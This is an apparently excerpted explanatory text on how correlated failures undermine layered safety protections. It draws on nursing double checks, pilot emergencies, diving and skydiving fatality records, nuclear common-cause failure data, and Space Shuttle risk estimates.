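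Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs and recorded no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. An evidence review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, rated only three of 13 studies as good, and only one of the three found a significant reduction in errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that none of the review's seven studies comparing error rates found fewer errors with single checks. PSQH also mentions that a second person can do harm, as in one study where some experienced nurses talked a less experienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error.

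Westbrook's team then tested properly independent checks in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses. Each nurse checked drugs both alone and as part of a pair, and the researchers had planted errors among the doses:

| | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

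Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This figure appears to describe each nurse's individual performance, because the pairs together found more errors than single nurses did. If each nurse misses 33.7 per cent of errors, and the two miss them independently, both should miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11 per cent. But the pairs missed 22 per cent, about twice as many.

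The second check brought no improvement for the less experienced nurses. The apparent drop from 73 to 67 per cent could be due to chance, but these nurses found 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Knowing that a second check was coming seems to have made the first check worse.

### Emergency procedures under surprise

A diving instructor can easily find out how often students perform an emergency ascent correctly when asked, but not how often they would do so in a real emergency.

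In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues compared how airline pilots respond to expected and unexpected emergencies. Eighteen pilots faced three emergencies in a simulator: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the emergencies came in the familiar form used in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Ordinary training tests therefore measured how pilots respond to an emergency they know is coming.

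Skills also fade at different rates. In a second study, Casner's team asked airline pilots to fly without their usual automation. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising that an instrument had failed. An emergency procedure often depends on first noticing a problem, so a person who can still perform the practised movements may start them too late.

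Divers have had a similar problem with buddy breathing, in which two people take turns with one mouthpiece. Glen Egstrom, who studied diving at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that pairs needed about 20 successful practice runs before they could be expected to do it without mistakes. After three months without practice, they made multiple mistakes again. A failure rate measured at the end of a course would therefore be too low for the same divers a few months later. If partners trained together and then stopped practising, both get worse at the same time, which is another source of correlation.

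People may also skip a procedure. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, included a seven-item double check of a drug. The median participant carried out one item. The most common was the dosage check, which fewer than half of participants did. An analyst who credits a written procedure as a layer of protection therefore also needs to know how often people follow it.

### Formulas for human dependence

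Analysts have to put some number on these effects. Many use formulas from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator. Suppose that a second person, working independently, would make an error with probability p. The handbook gives five possible probabilities that this person errs after the first person already has:

| Dependence | Formula | If p is 1% | If p is 10% |
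|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 6% | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 15% | 23% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 50% | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of complete dependence and independence. Under low dependence, it is as if the second person copied the first person's error in 1 case out of 20 and worked independently in the other 19. The second person's probability of error is then 1/20 × 1 + 19/20 × p, which equals (1 + 19p) / 20. Under moderate dependence, it is as if the second person copied the error in 1 case out of 7, and under high dependence, in 1 case out of 2.

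If two checkers would each miss 1 per cent of errors and are independent, both miss 1 error in 10,000. Under low dependence they both miss about 1 in 1,700, under moderate dependence 1 in 660, and under high dependence 1 in 200. As with the beta factor for equipment, better individual performance can't overcome the dependence. Even if the second checker would miss nothing when working alone, the formula for low dependence gives a 5 per cent chance of missing what the first checker missed. The second check can therefore reduce the risk by a factor of at most 20 under low dependence, 7 under moderate and 2 under high.

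The analyst picks a level after considering whether the two people are on the same team, work close together in time and place, and rely on the same information. Both the choice of level and the numbers 20, 7 and 2 are based on expert judgement rather than measurements of how often people fail together.

The experiments above allow a rough comparison. For the nurses, dividing the pair's miss rate by a single nurse's gives the chance that the second nurse misses an error after the first has missed it, if the first checks as well as a nurse working alone. Any loafing by the first nurse therefore counts as dependence too. For the circuit boards, Cymek and colleagues measured the second figure directly:

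| | Misses alone | Misses after the partner missed | Formula: low | Formula: moderate | Formula: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People checking after a robot | 15% | 34% | 20% | 27% | 58% |
| Experienced nurses | 37% | 48% | 40% | 46% | 68% |
| All nurses in the simulation | 34% | 66% | 37% | 43% | 67% |

The results mostly fall between moderate and high dependence, even though the nurses were following a strictly independent procedure. Cymek's inspectors who couldn't see each other's marks showed much less dependence, close to the formula for low dependence. So the formulas cover a realistic range, but these checkers missed between 15 and 60 per cent of errors. The experiments don't show whether the formulas are right for a checker who misses 1 per cent, where the choice of dependence level matters far more.

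The less experienced nurses don't fit any of the levels of dependence. Single nurses missed 27 per cent of errors and pairs missed 33 per cent, so the second nurse would have to miss 122 per cent of the errors the first one missed. Even complete dependence only makes the second person useless, so the formulas can't represent a second person who makes the first one less careful.

For the diver, suppose that all three layers fail through human error, such as fumbling the reserve valve. The reserve still fails 1 time in 50, and the formulas supply the buddy's and the ascent's failure probabilities after the earlier failures:

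| Dependence | Buddy fails | Ascent fails | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 20% | 1 in 25 million dives |
| Low | 14.5% | 24% | 1 in 14 million |
| Moderate | 23% | 31% | 1 in 7 million |
| High | 55% | 60% | 1 in 1.5 million |

The earlier example with trapped and panicking divers gave a risk of one death in 1.2 million dives, and high dependence gives nearly the same. Both calculations use an overall failure rate of 1 in 10 for the buddy. If that rate came from pool exercises, it would be too low for real dives, where the pair may already have separated. In the pool, the buddy is close by, expects the signal and has just practised the response.

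## Records of diving and parachuting accidents

Buddies have usually separated on fatal dives. In *A Temporal Comparison of 50 Years of Australian Scuba Diving Fatalities*, Lippmann (2025) examined 430 deaths between 1972 and 2021. Only 94 of the divers (22 per cent) had a buddy with them throughout the accident. Records like these come closest to testing a diver's layers of protection in real use, but they include very few of the occasions when a layer worked.

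### How often divers die

The best figures per diver come from two organisations that know how many members they have. The Divers Alert Network (DAN) sells accident insurance to divers, and the British Sub-Aqua Club (BSAC) is the sport's governing body in the UK. Vann and Lang (2011), in *Recreational Diving Fatalities Workshop Proceedings*, bring together their figures and several others:

| Group | Deaths | Source of the denominator |
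|---|---|---|
| DAN's insured members in America, 2000–2006 | 16.4 per 100,000 members a year | Insurance records |
| BSAC members, 2000–2006 | 14.4 per 100,000 members a year | Membership records |
| DAN's insured members in Europe, 1996–2008 | 71 per 100,000 members a year | Insurance records |
| All US divers | 3 to 6 per 100,000 divers a year | Surveys of the population |
| Students on training dives, 1989–2008 | 0.48 per 100,000 dives | 63 million logged dives |
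| BSAC members, 2007 | 0.54 per 100,000 dives | Survey |
| Other divers in the UK, 2007 | 1.03 per 100,000 dives | Survey |
| Divers in Orkney, Scotland | 4 per 100,000 dives | Estimate, with a range of 3 to 6 |

DAN's American rate comes from 187 death claims in about 1.1 million member-years. The claims are reliable, but people who buy diving insurance probably dive more often, or more ambitiously, than people who don't. That may be why European members, a small fraction of Europe's divers, died more than four times as often as American members.

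Deaths per dive are a better measure of risk, because somebody who dives twice a year has less exposure than somebody who dives every weekend. But hardly anybody counts dives, so apart from the students' logged dives, the denominators are mostly survey estimates. The per-member and per-dive rates are consistent with each other. If 14.4 BSAC members in 100,000 die each year, and 0.54 die per 100,000 dives, the average member makes about 27 dives a year, which is plausible. Lippmann also cites an estimate of 0.48 deaths per 100,000 dives for Australian residents. A reasonable figure for ordinary recreational diving is therefore one death in about 200,000 dives, although rates are much higher in some places.

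More recent records give the number of deaths but not the number of dives. BSAC's *Annual Diving Incident Report 2024* (2025) lists 12 deaths in the UK and uses BSAC membership as a stand-in for the amount of diving to look for trends. DIVE Magazine's *BSAC Annual Diving Incident Report 2023 published* gives 13 deaths for 2019, 16 for 2021 and 9 for 2023. The average is about 12 a year, and chance alone would often change a year's count by three or four, so these figures can't show whether British diving is getting safer.

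### From trigger to cause of death

Medical examiners usually record that a dead diver drowned, which gives little idea of what went wrong. Petar Denoble and colleagues looked further back in 947 deaths from 1992 to 2003, in *Common causes of open-circuit recreational diving fatalities* (2008). (Open-circuit equipment is ordinary scuba, in which the diver breathes out into the water.) They divided each accident into four steps:

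1. The trigger is the first thing to go wrong.
2. The disabling agent is the action or condition that turns the problem into an injury.
3. The disabling injury kills the diver, or leaves the diver unable to avoid drowning.
4. The cause of death is what the medical examiner writes down.

In an example from Lippmann, a diver with a faulty pressure gauge runs out of air and swims for the surface. The air in the diver's lungs expands as the water pressure falls, and the diver doesn't breathe out enough of it. Some of the air is forced into the bloodstream and blocks an artery, which is called an arterial gas embolism. The diver passes out and drowns. In the official record this is a drowning, but the disabling injury was the embolism, the disabling agent was the emergency ascent, and the trigger was the loss of gas.

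These were the most common findings at each step, as a share of the deaths that could be classified:

| Step | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Insufficient gas, 41% | Entrapment, 20% | Equipment problems, 15% |
| Disabling agent | Emergency ascent, 55% | Insufficient gas, 27% | Buoyancy trouble, 13% |
| Disabling injury | Asphyxia, 33% | Gas embolism, 29% | Heart problems, 26% |
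| Cause of death | Drowning, 70% | Gas embolism, 14% | Heart problems, 13% |

If the 41 per cent also holds for British and Australian divers, a shortage of gas starts a fatal accident about once in 500,000 dives. That is 50 times the risk calculated in the diving example, which used invented figures.

Vann and Lang's contributors attribute most gas problems to poor management of the supply, which usually means the diver didn't plan well or didn't watch the gauge. The initiating event and the failure of the first layer can therefore share a cause, because a diver who has lost track of the gas in the main cylinder may not have checked the reserve either.

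The emergency ascent is meant to be the last layer of protection, but it was also the most common disabling agent. Of the divers with gas embolism, 96 per cent had made an emergency ascent and 63 per cent had run short of gas. A diver with nothing to breathe still has to ascend, because staying down means certain drowning. The records don't give the failure rate of emergency ascents, because the 947 divers don't include those who reached the surface unhurt.

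Practising the ascent is dangerous too, so instructors can't measure how often this layer fails without injuring some students. A Belgian study in Vann and Lang's proceedings found that lung injuries were 100 to 400 times more likely on training dives, and 500 to 1,500 times more likely when the training included free ascents. Belgium's sport diving federations banned free-ascent training in 2006 and had since recorded no training-related lung injuries.

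Many divers who die never complete the steps that would bring them to the surface. In the 151 Australian deaths from 2000 to 2021 where investigators knew what had happened to the weights, only 26 divers had dropped them. Of the 137 divers for whom there was information about the buoyancy jacket, 44 had inflated it at least partly. An earlier analysis of 351 Australian deaths, which included some divers breathing through hoses from the surface, found that a third still had enough gas for a safe ascent, so a larger reserve would not have helped them. About a quarter had run out, and another 15 per cent were low.

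### One cause, several layers

A diver normally inflates the buoyancy jacket from the same cylinder that supplies the regulator, so running out of gas removes both the breathing supply and the easiest way to float. The jacket and the regulator nevertheless look like separate protections on an equipment list. In some of the American deaths, the diver reached the surface with no gas left and then drowned in rough water, unable to stay afloat or breathe through the regulator.

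Entrapment takes away more of a diver's protections. A diver caught in fishing line or lost inside a wreck can't ascend, keeps using gas, and may be out of the buddy's reach. Denoble and colleagues found entrapment in 40 per cent of the deaths from asphyxia, and the odds of entrapment were at least 30 times higher in those deaths than in deaths from other injuries.

A diver knocked unconscious by a heart attack still has gas but can't open a reserve valve or swim up, so only another person can help. Sixty per cent of the American divers whose hearts failed had felt ill, breathless or tired, or had chest pain, before entering the water. In Australia, heart problems rose from 12 per cent of disabling conditions in 1972–1999 to 26 per cent in 2000–2021, as the median age of the divers who died rose from 33 to 47. A layer that protects only against losing gas therefore covers a smaller share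 of the deaths than it used to.

In immersion pulmonary oedema, fluid builds up in the diver's lungs, and breathing becomes difficult even though the equipment is working. BSAC lists the signs that make its analysts suspect it. The diver may believe the regulator has failed, or signal "out of gas" with plenty left, and may then refuse a buddy's gas. Neither the reserve nor the buddy's supply helps, although both would pass any workshop test. The diver may also seem to be panicking, so someone reading a witness statement could easily record the wrong trigger.

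Bad conditions can weaken the layers before anything has gone wrong. In 40 of the deaths from 1972 to 1999 and 25 of those from 2000 to 2021, Lippmann identified a decision to dive in adverse conditions. Poor visibility makes it easy to lose a buddy, a strong current makes the diver work harder and use gas faster, and rough seas make the surface less safe. These conditions are like the stressful environments in Hughes's model of the two emergency pumps.

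### A buddy or a second cylinder

The Australian figures on buddies are the most detailed:

| Situation | 1972–1999 | 2000–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Set out alone | 26 | 24 |
| Separated before the accident | 117 | 77 |
| Separated during the accident | 43 | 29 |
| Still with a buddy | 41 | 53 |
| Not reported | 9 | 11 |
| Total deaths | 236 | 194 |

Excluding the unreported cases, 360 of these divers started with a companion, and 194 of them (54 per cent) were already separated from that companion when the trouble began. In those 194 cases, the companion, who was the second layer of protection, was gone before being needed.

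This is the best argument for carrying an independent gas supply. A second cylinder with its own regulator stays with the diver, can be tested before every dive, and doesn't depend on a partner noticing that something is wrong. British divers going deeper than 30 metres are encouraged to carry one, either as a small "pony" cylinder or as one of a pair of full-sized cylinders. Some divers argue that with two complete gas supplies they can safely dive alone. A solo diver plans on having no help, so the plan can't fail because help is missing. There is also no inexperienced partner who needs looking after or might grab the regulator in a panic.

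The argument against solo diving is that a second cylinder replaces a buddy's gas but not the buddy's ability to cut a diver free from a net, bring an unconscious diver to the surface or call an ambulance. BSAC's basic course teaches divers to lift an unresponsive buddy to the surface. A solo diver also has to manage both gas supplies, and one who plans carelessly can use up two cylinders as well as one. Cave divers guard against this with a rule described in Divers Alert Network's *Dive Safety*, which allots a third of the gas to the way in, a third to the way out and a third to anything unexpected. The diver has to turn back on time to keep the last third in reserve.

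A diver who suddenly loses gas at depth seems better off with a tested second supply than with a buddy ten metres away, but the second supply is useless in a heart attack. Carrying the extra cylinder and staying close to a buddy covers both emergencies, so the disagreement is over whether carrying the cylinder justifies diving alone.

Extra equipment can also add new ways to fail. Rebreathers recycle the diver's breath, removing carbon dioxide and adding oxygen, which allows much longer dives. In a 2013 analysis of 181 recreational rebreather deaths from 1998 to 2010, Andrew Fock estimated that the death rate was about ten times that of ordinary scuba. He also estimated that a rebreather is 25 times as likely to have a component failure as a pair of connected cylinders, but that a separate "bailout" supply can offset this. About two thirds of the fatal dives involved a high-risk dive or high-risk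 behaviour, so the tenfold difference isn't all due to the machine. His rate also depends on the number of rebreather users, which he estimated from industry discussions and training figures.

### The dives that nobody records

The Australian deaths alone can't show that separation is deadly, although they seem to. To calculate the risk, an analyst also needs to know how often divers separate on dives that end well.

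Of the divers who died after setting out with company, 54 per cent had separated before the accident. If 10 per cent of pairs are separated at a typical moment, a separated diver would be about ten times as likely to get into fatal trouble as one still with a buddy. If half of all pairs are separated, the same deaths would mean that the risk is only about 1.2 times as high.

The same problem affects solo diving. In 12 per cent of the Australian deaths with known circumstances, the diver had set out alone. If 5 per cent of all dives are solo, a solo dive is about 2.6 times as dangerous as one with company. If 25 per cent are solo, it is less than half as dangerous. BSAC's finding that half of the 2024 deaths involved solo diving or separation is also hard to interpret without knowing how many dives involve either.

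Even the right denominator wouldn't prove that separation causes deaths. Poor visibility separates buddies and is also dangerous in itself. A diver who is already low on gas or feeling unwell may leave their buddy to go up early, in which case the problem caused the separation.

Death records also omit successful rescues. The 94 Australians who died with a buddy present are the buddy system's recorded failures. If buddies fail 1 time in 10, they saved 846 other people over those 50 years, and if they fail 1 time in 2, they saved 94. The death records are consistent with either rate. At the workshop where Vann and Lang's contributors met, Steve Barsky, who investigates diving accidents, described a typical unrecorded rescue. A divemaster pulls someone out of the water and into the boat, and nobody files a report because the person doesn't need resuscitation.

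The British Sub-Aqua Club (BSAC) also collects reports of incidents that people survive. Its 2024 report lists 239 UK incidents, including the 12 deaths. But many of the reports come from volunteers, and a diver who calmly hands a buddy a regulator probably doesn't think of it as an incident to report.

Two epidemiologists at the workshop, Kristen Kucera and Stephen Marshall, described a method that avoids some of these problems. A case-crossover study compares the dive that went wrong with earlier dives by the same person. If divers had separated from their buddies on most of the fatal dives but on few of their earlier ones, their age, health and training couldn't explain the difference, because the same people made both sets of dives. Researchers would still need to allow for the conditions on the day, and a dead diver's relatives and buddies may not remember the earlier dives well.

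### Reserve parachutes

Parachuting has much better records of backup use than diving. A skydiver carries a main parachute and a reserve. If the main malfunctions, the jumper normally releases it, which is called cutting away, and opens the reserve. Most jumpers also have an automatic activation device, which opens the reserve if they are still falling fast close to the ground.

The United States Parachute Association (USPA) surveys its members every year. According to its *How Safe is Skydiving?*, members made about 3.47 million jumps in 2025 and used their reserve parachutes 4,777 times, or once in 726 jumps. Sixteen people died, a rate of 0.46 per 100,000 jumps. In 2024, 9 people died in 3.88 million jumps, or 0.23 per 100,000, the lowest rate in the table. A jump therefore carries roughly the same risk of death as a recreational dive, or somewhat less, though a jump takes much less time.

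With 4,777 uses a year, an analyst can roughly estimate how often the reserve fails when a jumper needs it. Even if all 16 deaths in 2025 followed a failed reserve, the failure rate would be about 1 in 300. The real rate must be lower, because many jumpers die under parachutes that work. *2024 ISC Safety Survey Report* (McNulty, 2025) covers 41 countries that recorded 27 deaths in 7.28 million jumps. At least 20 of the 27 jumpers appear to have had one good parachute. If jumpers in those countries needed a reserve as often as Americans did in 2025, they used reserves about 10,000 times, and the other seven deaths would give a failure rate of about 1 in 1,400.

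That is a rough estimate of the reserve's term in the chain rule. The count of reserve uses may omit malfunctions in which the jumper never reached for the reserve, even though those malfunctions are also demands on the layer.

The main and the reserve can fail together. In one case from McNulty's list of deaths, the main opened with a brake released on one side and its lines twisted. The jumper cut it away, and the reserve opened with the same two faults. The main's failure can also put the jumper in a bad position for opening the reserve. Parachutist's *A Widespread Improvement* (2024) describes a man whose main spun violently after two lines broke. He cut it away while curled up on his back, and his leg caught in the lines of the opening reserve. The article counts eight such entanglements in the US since 1999, very few compared with the thousands of reserves that open each year.

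The layers can also interfere with each other. In the same year, a wingsuit jumper spun towards the ground under a faulty main parachute without cutting it away. His activation device worked as designed, but the small parachute that pulls out the reserve tangled in the main's lines. Parachutist's *The 2024 Non-Fatal Incident Summary Part Two* describes a similar case, in which a device left in student mode released the reserve into a main that was already malfunctioning. The two parachutes tangled, and the jumper was seriously injured. An activation device protects a jumper well when neither parachute has been opened, but it can't cut away a faulty main before releasing the reserve.

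The device has been very successful against that one danger. USPA's *A Positive Direction*, which covers the deaths of 2021, reports a sixth straight year in which nobody died without opening a parachute. It attributes this to activation devices and a habit of opening the main parachute higher. McNulty counts 58 lives saved by the devices in 2024, more than twice the number of deaths. Diving has no comparable count of people saved by a reserve cylinder.

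### Whether safer equipment invites more risk

Skydivers now die most often under a parachute that has opened properly, as in 15 of the 27 deaths McNulty reports. In the US in 2023, 6 of the 10 skydivers who died were landing working parachutes, and 4 of the 6 had deliberately made a steep turn near the ground to build up speed. Jumpers do this to skim across the landing area at 60 miles an hour or more, often under parachutes far smaller than any on sale in the early 1990s.

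Skydivers attribute this to people taking more chances as their gear gets safer, which keeps the death rate the same. They call this Booth's second rule, after the equipment designer Bill Booth, and psychologists call the general idea risk compensation. If the rule were right, adding a layer would be pointless in the long run, and an analyst who multiplied in the layer's failure probability would badly underestimate the risk.

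McNulty's yearly figures allow a rough test. They include the share of deaths related to the use or non-use of an activation device, which was over half in the early 1990s and is now about zero. Pooling three years at a time gives these rates:

| Years | All deaths per 100,000 jumps | Related to an activation device | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 1999–2001 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
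| 2022–2024 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

During the 1990s, deaths of the kind the device can prevent fell by 0.50 per 100,000 jumps, while other deaths rose by 0.20. The rise offset two fifths of the fall, which is consistent with partial risk compensation. But the other deaths later fell below their starting level, even though far more people now carry the device. The overall rate dropped by about two thirds, so Booth's rule is wrong as a prediction of a constant death rate.

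The rise in the 1990s may not have been compensation, because small, fast parachutes were coming onto the market at the same time and jumpers might have bought them with or without a device to open the reserve. There was no comparison group of jumpers who had the new parachutes but no device. McNulty also warns against comparing one year with another, because different countries reply each time. The long-term fall is more certain, since it also appears in Finland, France, Norway and Sweden, which have kept consistent records since 1963. Those four countries had one death in about 81,000 jumps over the whole period and one in 224,000 from 2020 to 2024.

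If all 58 jumpers saved by the device would otherwise have died, they would have added 0.80 deaths per 100,000 jumps, close to the 0.90 that the device might have prevented in 1993–1995. So jumpers seem to reach the point where only the device can save them about as often as they did 30 years ago. They don't seem to have become much more careless or more careful about opening a parachute. McNulty calls the number of saves a cause for concern.

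Evidence from diving is thinner and mixed. Vann and Lang's British contributors say that better drysuits have lengthened dives from 20 or 30 minutes to an hour or more, because divers no longer get cold. Longer dives require longer decompression stops, during which a direct ascent is unsafe. But the contributors also report that British divers increasingly use nitrox, a breathing gas with extra oxygen, and mostly keep its benefit as a safety margin instead of using it to shorten their stops.

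Risk compensation can therefore change parts of the calculation other than the new layer's reliability. A diver who buys a second cylinder and then starts exploring wrecks is better protected when gas is lost, but will lose gas more often and will sometimes have no clear way up. An analyst who adds the cylinder to the old calculation without changing the other numbers is assuming that the diver still dives in the same places.

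## Predicted and observed failure rates in reactors, aircraft and spacecraft

Divers rarely calculate the risk of a dive beforehand, so their accident records can't be used to test such calculations. Nuclear and space engineers publish predictions, and some of their systems have since run long enough to test those predictions. The nuclear industry also keeps unusually detailed records of how often identical parts fail together.

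### Common-cause failures at nuclear plants

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its analysts read the reports that plants file after equipment failures and look for events that meet four conditions, according to Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*:

1. Two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate.
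2. They do so close enough together in time to put the system's job in doubt.
3. A single shared cause explains the failures and could affect the other components in the group.
4. The cause isn't a failure of some other piece of equipment. A dead power supply that stops two pumps therefore doesn't count.

Many events are ambiguous. Three valves may have deteriorated without failing, or two pumps may have failed a week apart. The analysts therefore score each event for how badly the components deteriorated, how close together in time the failures were and how certain it is that they shared a cause. In one of Ma and Kvarfordt's examples, an event with three deteriorated components counts as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

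Across all component types, about 2 per cent of failure events in a pair disable both members. Each such event includes two component failures, so about 4 per cent of component failures also disable the partner, a beta factor of 0.04. This is within the 1 to 10 per cent that engineers get from the standard checklist, but below the 7 to 40 per cent that Littlewood collected from older measurements. If each of two pumps fails on 1 demand in 1,000, both fail on about 1 in 25,000, 40 times as often as if they failed independently. In groups of three, about 0.5 per cent of failure events disable all three. Three such pumps would all fail on about 1 demand in 73,000, instead of 1 in a billion if they failed independently.

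These fractions, estimated from 1997 to 2015 data, are about half the previous estimates, which used data from 1991 to 2005. The shared fraction seems to have fallen at US nuclear plants, though Littlewood worried that it would rise as parts improved.

The shared fraction of failures varies widely between components. It is highest for travelling screens, the moving meshes that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme conditions clog one screen of a pair, they clog both in about 15 per cent of events. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the figure is about 1 per cent. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shared fraction for failures with environmental causes is two to three times the average. An analyst estimating whether both pumps will survive a storm should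 therefore not use the average for all pump failures.

Common-cause failures have also become so rare that their rates are hard to estimate. The database has 164 events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and only two of those 13 were complete failures of every component in the group. Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will become harder still and may need a new method. Several countries have pooled their records since 1994 through a project described in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report*.

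With so few events, the estimate for a particular component can depend mostly on the analyst's starting estimate. Ma and Kvarfordt start from the average for all components and adjust it using each component's own record. For one type of turbine-driven pump, they counted 60 single failures and no shared ones in their first edition, which gave a shared fraction of about 0.6 per cent. They then noticed that most of the plants in the sample had only one such pump, so a shared failure was impossible there. Only five plants had at least two, and none of those pumps had failed to start. The revised estimate was therefore just the average for all components, 2 per cent, which was more than three times the first estimate.

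These figures also cover only similar components in the same system of one reactor, so they don't measure how often a pump and its operator fail together, or how often a flood disables equipment at two neighbouring reactors. A diver's reserve, buddy and ascent are even less alike, so no database of this kind could show how their failures are correlated.

### The Shuttle before Challenger

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to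 lose only one.

Feynman thought the record of earlier rockets was a better guide. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. He allowed that a mature design might fail 1 time in 50, and one made with great care slightly less than 1 time in 100. The Shuttle had two solid boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster meant a risk of about 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

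Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. NASA's managers put the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own rough estimate on the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for one engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, or 1 per 500 engine-missions, and concluded that nobody could justify a figure below 1 in 500 for the whole mission. Over two decades later, a detailed NASA assessment put the risk of a catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652, much closer to his figure and the NASA engineers' than to the managers'.

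The managers' 1 in 100,000 may not have been NASA's only official estimate. In 1996 a NASA director told the Los Angeles Times that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000 (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*). Both figures are hard to reconcile with the Shuttle's record of two losses in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39 per cent.

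### NASA's estimates in hindsight

The early Shuttle flights were probably riskier than even the engineers thought. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years, to the Shuttle as it had been at each stage. The model was a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of all the accident sequences analysts have identified. It gave a risk of about 1 in 10 for the early flights.

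Published risk estimates for the first shuttle flight differ. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites Hamlin's paper for a risk of 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a newspaper report of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. The newspaper described an internal study seven months before Hamlin presented the paper, so NASA may have revised the number.

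Ejection seats are another likely explanation. The first four flights each carried two astronauts in ejection seats, and the accident scenarios behind the 1 in 12 figure include the seats failing to save the crew. A later NASA study, also called *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists disabling the seats among the changes that raised the risk. If the seats saved the crew in a quarter of accidents, a 1 in 9 risk of losing the vehicle would mean a 1 in 12 risk of losing the crew. For the first flight, 1 in 12 is the better figure to quote because it comes from the published paper and applies to that flight alone.

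A risk of 1 in 10 on each of the first 25 flights would give an expected 2.5 losses, and there was one. The chance of so few is about 27 per cent, so the hindsight figure could be right, but it could also be somewhat too high. Here are the earlier estimates compared with it. The two from outside consultants come from a longer version of a paper by Benjamin and colleagues:

| Estimate | Risk of loss per flight | How far below 1 in 10 |
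|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100 | 10 times |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 3.5 times |

Wiggins relied on engineering judgement. Weatherwax made more use of failure records and came closest.

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimated what a detailed risk assessment of the whole Shuttle would have found before the Challenger accident, since nobody had made one. They took Hamlin's results and lowered the risks from solid rocket failure and falling debris, which had destroyed Challenger and Columbia respectively, to their much smaller modern values. They treated the result as the risk that analysts would have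 recognised at the time. The actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times as high. By the 87th flight, it was about three times as high as the recognised risk.

The factor of five depends on how much the hypothetical analysts are assumed to have overlooked. Before the accidents, NASA knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle, but it underestimated both dangers. Analysts might have come closer than a factor of five if they had taken the reports of damaged seals seriously, or done much worse if managers had put pressure on them.

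Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell little as NASA gained experience over the first 25 flights, then fell sharply after each of the accidents. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. In the late 1990s the risk rose by about 80 per cent, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. An assessment made before that change would have become badly out of date even if no accident had followed.

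*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes the full assessment NASA had by 2009, which put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Hamlin and colleagues note that this agrees with the record at the time of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But the analysts already knew about both accidents when they built the model, so the agreement is a weak test. The 22 flights after Columbia were all safe, but the chance of that was 77 per cent at a risk of 1 in 85, and it would have been likely at much lower risks too.

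The assessment also shows that the Shuttle is only a partial test of multiplying the failure probabilities of layers, because most of its five largest risks left the crew with little or no backup. These were strikes by tiny meteoroids or orbiting debris, an exploding main engine, debris during launch, crew error during the return, and failure of a solid rocket. Together they made up two thirds of the total risk, while common-cause failures of the electrical and auxiliary power systems made up about 3 per cent. NASA's early estimates were wrong mainly because they gave the wrong probabilities to dangerous single events, an error an analyst could make even after treating the dependence between layers correctly.

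### New rockets and proven ones

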